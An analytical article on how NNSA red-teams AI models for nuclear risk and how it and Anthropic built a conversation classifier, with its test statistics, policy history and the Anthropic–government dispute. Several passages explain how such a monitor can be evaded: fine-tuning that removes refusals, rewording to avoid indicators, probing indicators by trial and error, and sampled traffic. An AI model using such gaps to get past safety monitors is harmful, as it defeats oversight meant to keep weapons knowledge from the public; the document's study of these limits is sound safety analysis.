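Even if nothing leaks from the enclaves, a public model may work out something secret from public sources. The company that made the model lacks the clearance needed to recognise the secret, and NNSA would disclose it by confirming the answer.

A request to block an answer can reveal it. Suppose a model gives eight different values for a classified number when users ask repeatedly, and officials ask the company to block only the correct one. Anyone who tries all eight can identify the correct value because it is the one that's blocked. If the company instead blocked every question about the number, users would learn only that the subject is sensitive. A safe filter therefore has to be fairly coarse, so it also blocks harmless questions.

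NNSA and Anthropic have tried a method that avoids confirming individual answers. Anthropic lent NNSA its models for testing in a classified environment. NNSA then described to Anthropic what worrying conversations look like, and the company used that description to build a filter.

### The 2024 order to test models

In October 2024, President Biden made testing AI models for nuclear risks a standing task. In national security memorandum NSM-25, the White House (2024) gave the Department of Energy 120 days to develop a quick way to test whether models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. NNSA was to do most of the work, and its tests could use Restricted Data and classified threat information. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute would lead unclassified testing for most other dangers, but the memorandum explicitly excluded nuclear risk from its job.

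Under the memorandum, NNSA was supposed to build automated tests and keep them up to date. It also had to set up an interface for red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do something harmful, and legal arrangements for moving models into its facilities. These could be government models, company models or open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. NNSA had 30 days after getting a leading model to finish an initial evaluation. It was to test models as it received them and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which can get past a model's refusals.

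The department also had to tell the President each year whether corrective action was needed, including action to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data. Officials evidently thought a model might reveal such data, though this does not show that one had. The White House also asked agencies to reconsider how they declassify documents, because AI systems could already extract new insights from redacted data. The same concern applies to anything NNSA gives a company, since a capable model might learn more from a list that reveals little to a human reader.

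The 120-day deadline fell in February 2025, a month after Biden left office. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which does not similarly order NNSA to test models. The new memorandum directs the Energy Secretary and other officials to form partnerships with willing companies to protect American AI, and lists joint red-teaming as one possible activity. Its other instructions to the Energy Department are mostly about using AI, such as applying the Genesis Mission to national security and sharing data and models between classified networks.

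The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives "ideological mandates" and dependence on single suppliers as reasons for dropping the old memorandum. Neither is an objection to nuclear testing. The new memorandum also provided for a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain a testing order that the public cannot see.

NNSA can still test models without a presidential order, as it did before October 2024. But the public rules no longer require it to finish an evaluation in 30 days or send the President an annual report.

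### Red-teaming Claude

NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, six months before Biden's memorandum. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. According to Axios, the pilot was to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This arrangement brings the model to the classified information. NNSA staff can ask it classified questions and judge the replies against what they know, without the questions or replies reaching the company's ordinary servers. It resembles the one-way delivery of OpenAI's model to Los Alamos, except that the purpose here is to examine the model using the laboratories' knowledge, not to support weapons work.

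Anthropic did not disclose the findings, though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Claude ever produced anything secret. The two sides later decided to build a filter, but this is weak evidence of danger because they could also have wanted one as a precaution.

### How they built the classifier

The filter is a classifier, an automated system that labels a conversation as concerning or benign. Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter and describes these steps:

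1. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators. They distinguish possible weapons work from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team.
2. Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier that could label conversations in real time.
3. The company used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign.
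4. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.
5. The company revised the classifier using NNSA's comments, and the two sides repeated the cycle.
6. Anthropic deployed the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic.

Synthetic prompts solved a problem for both NNSA, which could not share everything it knew, and Anthropic, which did not want to share its users' conversations. An Anthropic spokesperson cited user privacy as the reason for generating the prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

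NNSA's check also reveals much less than a check of Claude's answers would. An official who agrees that a question is worrying does not confirm any particular design or number. The company learns roughly what the government considers worrying, and it needs to know that to build a filter.

But this test is limited because NNSA supplied both the indicators and the example prompts. The results mainly show whether Anthropic understood the agency's idea of a worrying conversation. They are weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch someone who approaches the subject in a way NNSA did not anticipate. If the final test reuses earlier prompts, the classifier can also look more accurate than it is, because the developers may have fitted it to those examples during repeated revisions.

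### What the test results show

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The remaining 5.2% are concerning prompts that the tool missed. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described them as benign conversations that the tool had wrongly flagged, and Axios later corrected the article. The difference matters because a missed prompt could help someone build a weapon, whereas a false alarm mostly wastes a reviewer's time or inconveniences a student.

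The three percentages also reveal roughly how many of the test prompts were concerning. Let *p* be that share. All the errors were misses, so

1 − 0.052*p* = 0.962

and *p* is about 0.73. Nearly three quarters of the prompts were therefore concerning. FedScoop gives the total as more than 300. A set of 300 would contain about 219 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only 81 benign ones.

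Finding no errors among 81 benign prompts does not mean that the error rate is zero. If the true false-positive rate were 3.7%, the chance of seeing no false positives would still be

(1 − 0.037)⁸¹ ≈ 5%

By the usual 95% standard, the test can't rule out a rate of about 3.7%. With 219 concerning prompts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%. Both ranges assume that the prompts represent real conversations, which is doubtful because a company generated them to be clear examples.

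### When concerning conversations are very rare

A false-positive rate of 3.7% would be tolerable if most conversations were concerning, as they were in the test. On a public chatbot almost none are. Suppose, as an invented example, that the classifier reads a million conversations and 100 of them are concerning. It flags 95 of these and misses five. The number of false alarms depends on a rate that the test could not measure precisely:

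| False-positive rate | Concerning conversations flagged | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are concerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 95 | about 37,000 | 0.26% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

At the highest rate, a reviewer would have to read about 390 flagged conversations to find one that was concerning. Automatically blocking every flagged conversation would interrupt tens of thousands of legitimate users. All three rates are consistent with the published test.

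Anthropic would need to run the classifier on about 30,000 benign prompts without a single error to show that its false-positive rate is below 0.01%. It would be easier to measure the share of real conversations that the classifier flags. If nearly all of those conversations are benign, that share is close to the false-positive rate, or above it. Anthropic could publish the share without revealing any of NNSA's indicators, and outsiders would learn more from it than from the 96% accuracy figure.

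Anthropic has reported that the classifier raises false alarms on real traffic. When news from the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some of their conversations. The company then used hierarchical summarization, a second review that looks at several flagged conversations together. With the extra context, this review correctly identified the conversations as discussions of current events.

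A second review of flagged conversations can help a great deal. Suppose that in the worst case above it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the concerning conversations. That leaves about 370 benign conversations and 90 concerning ones, so about one flag in five is concerning instead of one in 390. But the system now misses about 10 of the 100 concerning conversations instead of five, because the review wrongly clears about five and can't recover the five that the classifier didn't flag.

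These percentages are invented, and the gain would be smaller if the second review often made the same mistakes as the classifier. For instance, both might misjudge a historian who asks detailed questions about old weapons.

The classifier also misses anything it does not read. Anthropic has not said what percentage of traffic it monitors. If it were a random 10%, the system would catch only about 9.5% of concerning conversations. But weapons work takes more than one conversation. Someone who had 20 of them would have a chance of

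1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.948)²⁰ ≈ 86%

of setting off at least one flag, if the classifier's misses were independent. They would not be entirely independent, because a user whose wording got past the filter once would probably get past it again.

Anthropic also reports a small accidental test. Some of its red-teamers, who did not know the company had deployed the classifier, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This shows that the classifier works outside the original test set, but professional testers may write more obvious prompts than a cautious spy would.

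### Objections to the classifier

According to the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf doubts that Claude has any nuclear secrets to give away and regards Anthropic's promise as a magic trick and security theatre.

Anthropic argues for caution, saying that developers can already take useful steps against a risk that may grow as models improve. That is a reasonable reply, since Livermore's physicists showed in the 1960s how far a capable person can get with public information. The classifier also judges the conversation, so it could flag someone who wants a weapon and is asking for help with ordinary engineering, even if Claude has no secret information.

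But Khlaaf's objection would carry less weight if Anthropic and NNSA published some evidence of danger. For nuclear weapons, the public has only a test on synthetic prompts and an account of some false alarms. There is more public evidence for biology. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

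Some of the secrecy is justified. If NNSA published its indicators, people could word their questions to avoid them. A user might also discover some of the indicators by trial and error, especially if the company blocks a flagged conversation immediately. Flagging a conversation without telling the user reveals less, but Claude may then keep answering while the company decides what to do.

Sharing the method has a similar drawback. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that any developer could build a similar filter with NNSA. This would make it harder for a user whom Claude turns away to get help from a competitor's chatbot. But each company that receives the indicators is another place they could leak from.

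### Other developers

No other developer appears to have announced a nuclear classifier built with NNSA. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* also reports that OpenAI's cleared researchers advise the weapons laboratories on safety, but this is different from NNSA testing what ChatGPT might tell the public.

Other companies let the government test their models for national security risks. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already done. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards. The new agreements allow testing in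 classified environments, so NNSA could contribute, but the article does not mention the agency.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, NNSA's closest partner in this work, refused the Pentagon's contract terms in February 2026. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*). The order covered NNSA even though the dispute had nothing to do with NNSA's tests.

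An NNSA spokesperson said in March that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Losing access to Claude would have affected many laboratory staff. According to Anthropic, Lawrence Livermore had decided in 2025 to make Claude available to about 10,000 staff, for research that included nuclear deterrence.

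The courts have since split. On 27 August a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic over the broader restrictions on agencies. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's own decision to label the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon has stopped using its products (MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). NNSA is part of the Energy Department, so the California ruling probably matters more to it. NNSA does not appear to have announced whether it still tests Claude.

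The June memorandum leaves the government some room to lend its knowledge. The White House told agencies to end contracts for national security systems with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". They must report each exception to the White House within 30 days.

The classifier runs on Anthropic's systems and doesn't depend on the government buying Claude. Anthropic listed the classifier's development among "past projects" in an announcement about the Genesis Mission, which suggests that the joint work was largely finished before the dispute. The dispute puts the classifier's maintenance at risk, because new models may be able to help in ways that the 2025 indicators don't cover, and only NNSA can check new indicators against classified knowledge.

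In June 2026, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which tests models for hacking ability, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 because of the dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). When a government stops buying from a company, it can also make it harder for its own experts to study that company's models.

### The confidential federal framework

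The government does have a newer system for testing models before release, which President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the Treasury, NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework and a classified way to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. If the NSA director decides that a model is powerful enough, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

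The order does not name the Energy Department or NNSA. It tells officials to coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate", which could include them, but it covers only cyber abilities. The framework was ready by early August, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes it as a test of hacking. A company could therefore participate fully without anyone checking its model for knowledge of nuclear weapons.

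The framework's text was still confidential in September, so it is hard to be certain. According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or reveal who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to release the framework.

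Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the two June directives as a turn towards caution after the administration had given companies a relatively free hand. That is fair for cyberattacks, but the public rules on nuclear weapons became looser because the President cancelled an explicit order to test models without a comparable replacement.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the framework for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards while cleared agencies keep the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money.

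This would be harder to arrange for nuclear weapons. NNSA wrote the indicators for Anthropic's classifier and also checked the labels. Weapons scientists are the people best qualified to find mistakes in that work, and most of them work at NNSA's own laboratories. The three laboratories could review each other's work, as they already do with weapon designs, but they all depend on NNSA.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (late 2026) proposes giving the Energy Department's laboratories a formal role again. They would work with the government's standards institute and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI, including for weapons of mass destruction, and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The proposal is modelled on the department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities, which require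 stronger protection at more dangerous sites.

### Models that nobody has to submit

All current arrangements depend on the developer's consent. In its June order, the White House ruled out using the order to require a licence or approval for new models. An American company that declines to take part could still face prosecution under the Atomic Energy Act if its model communicated Restricted Data.

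Open-weight models are a harder case even when the developer cooperates. NNSA can easily obtain them, and Biden's memorandum provided for testing them, but users run them on their own computers, where no company reads the conversations. A developer could decide to withhold the weights if the model were tested before publication. Once the weights are published, the government can only use testing to learn what people already have.

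Foreign developers have little reason to send an unreleased model to an American nuclear weapons agency. Under the June memorandum, the Director of National Intelligence must prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten national security. Officials may therefore learn what some of these models can do, but they cannot make the developers install a classifier.

The classifier's value depends on how far ahead closed American models are in weapons physics. If a downloadable model is just as good, someone who expects Claude to flag the conversation can use that model instead, and nobody will see the questions.
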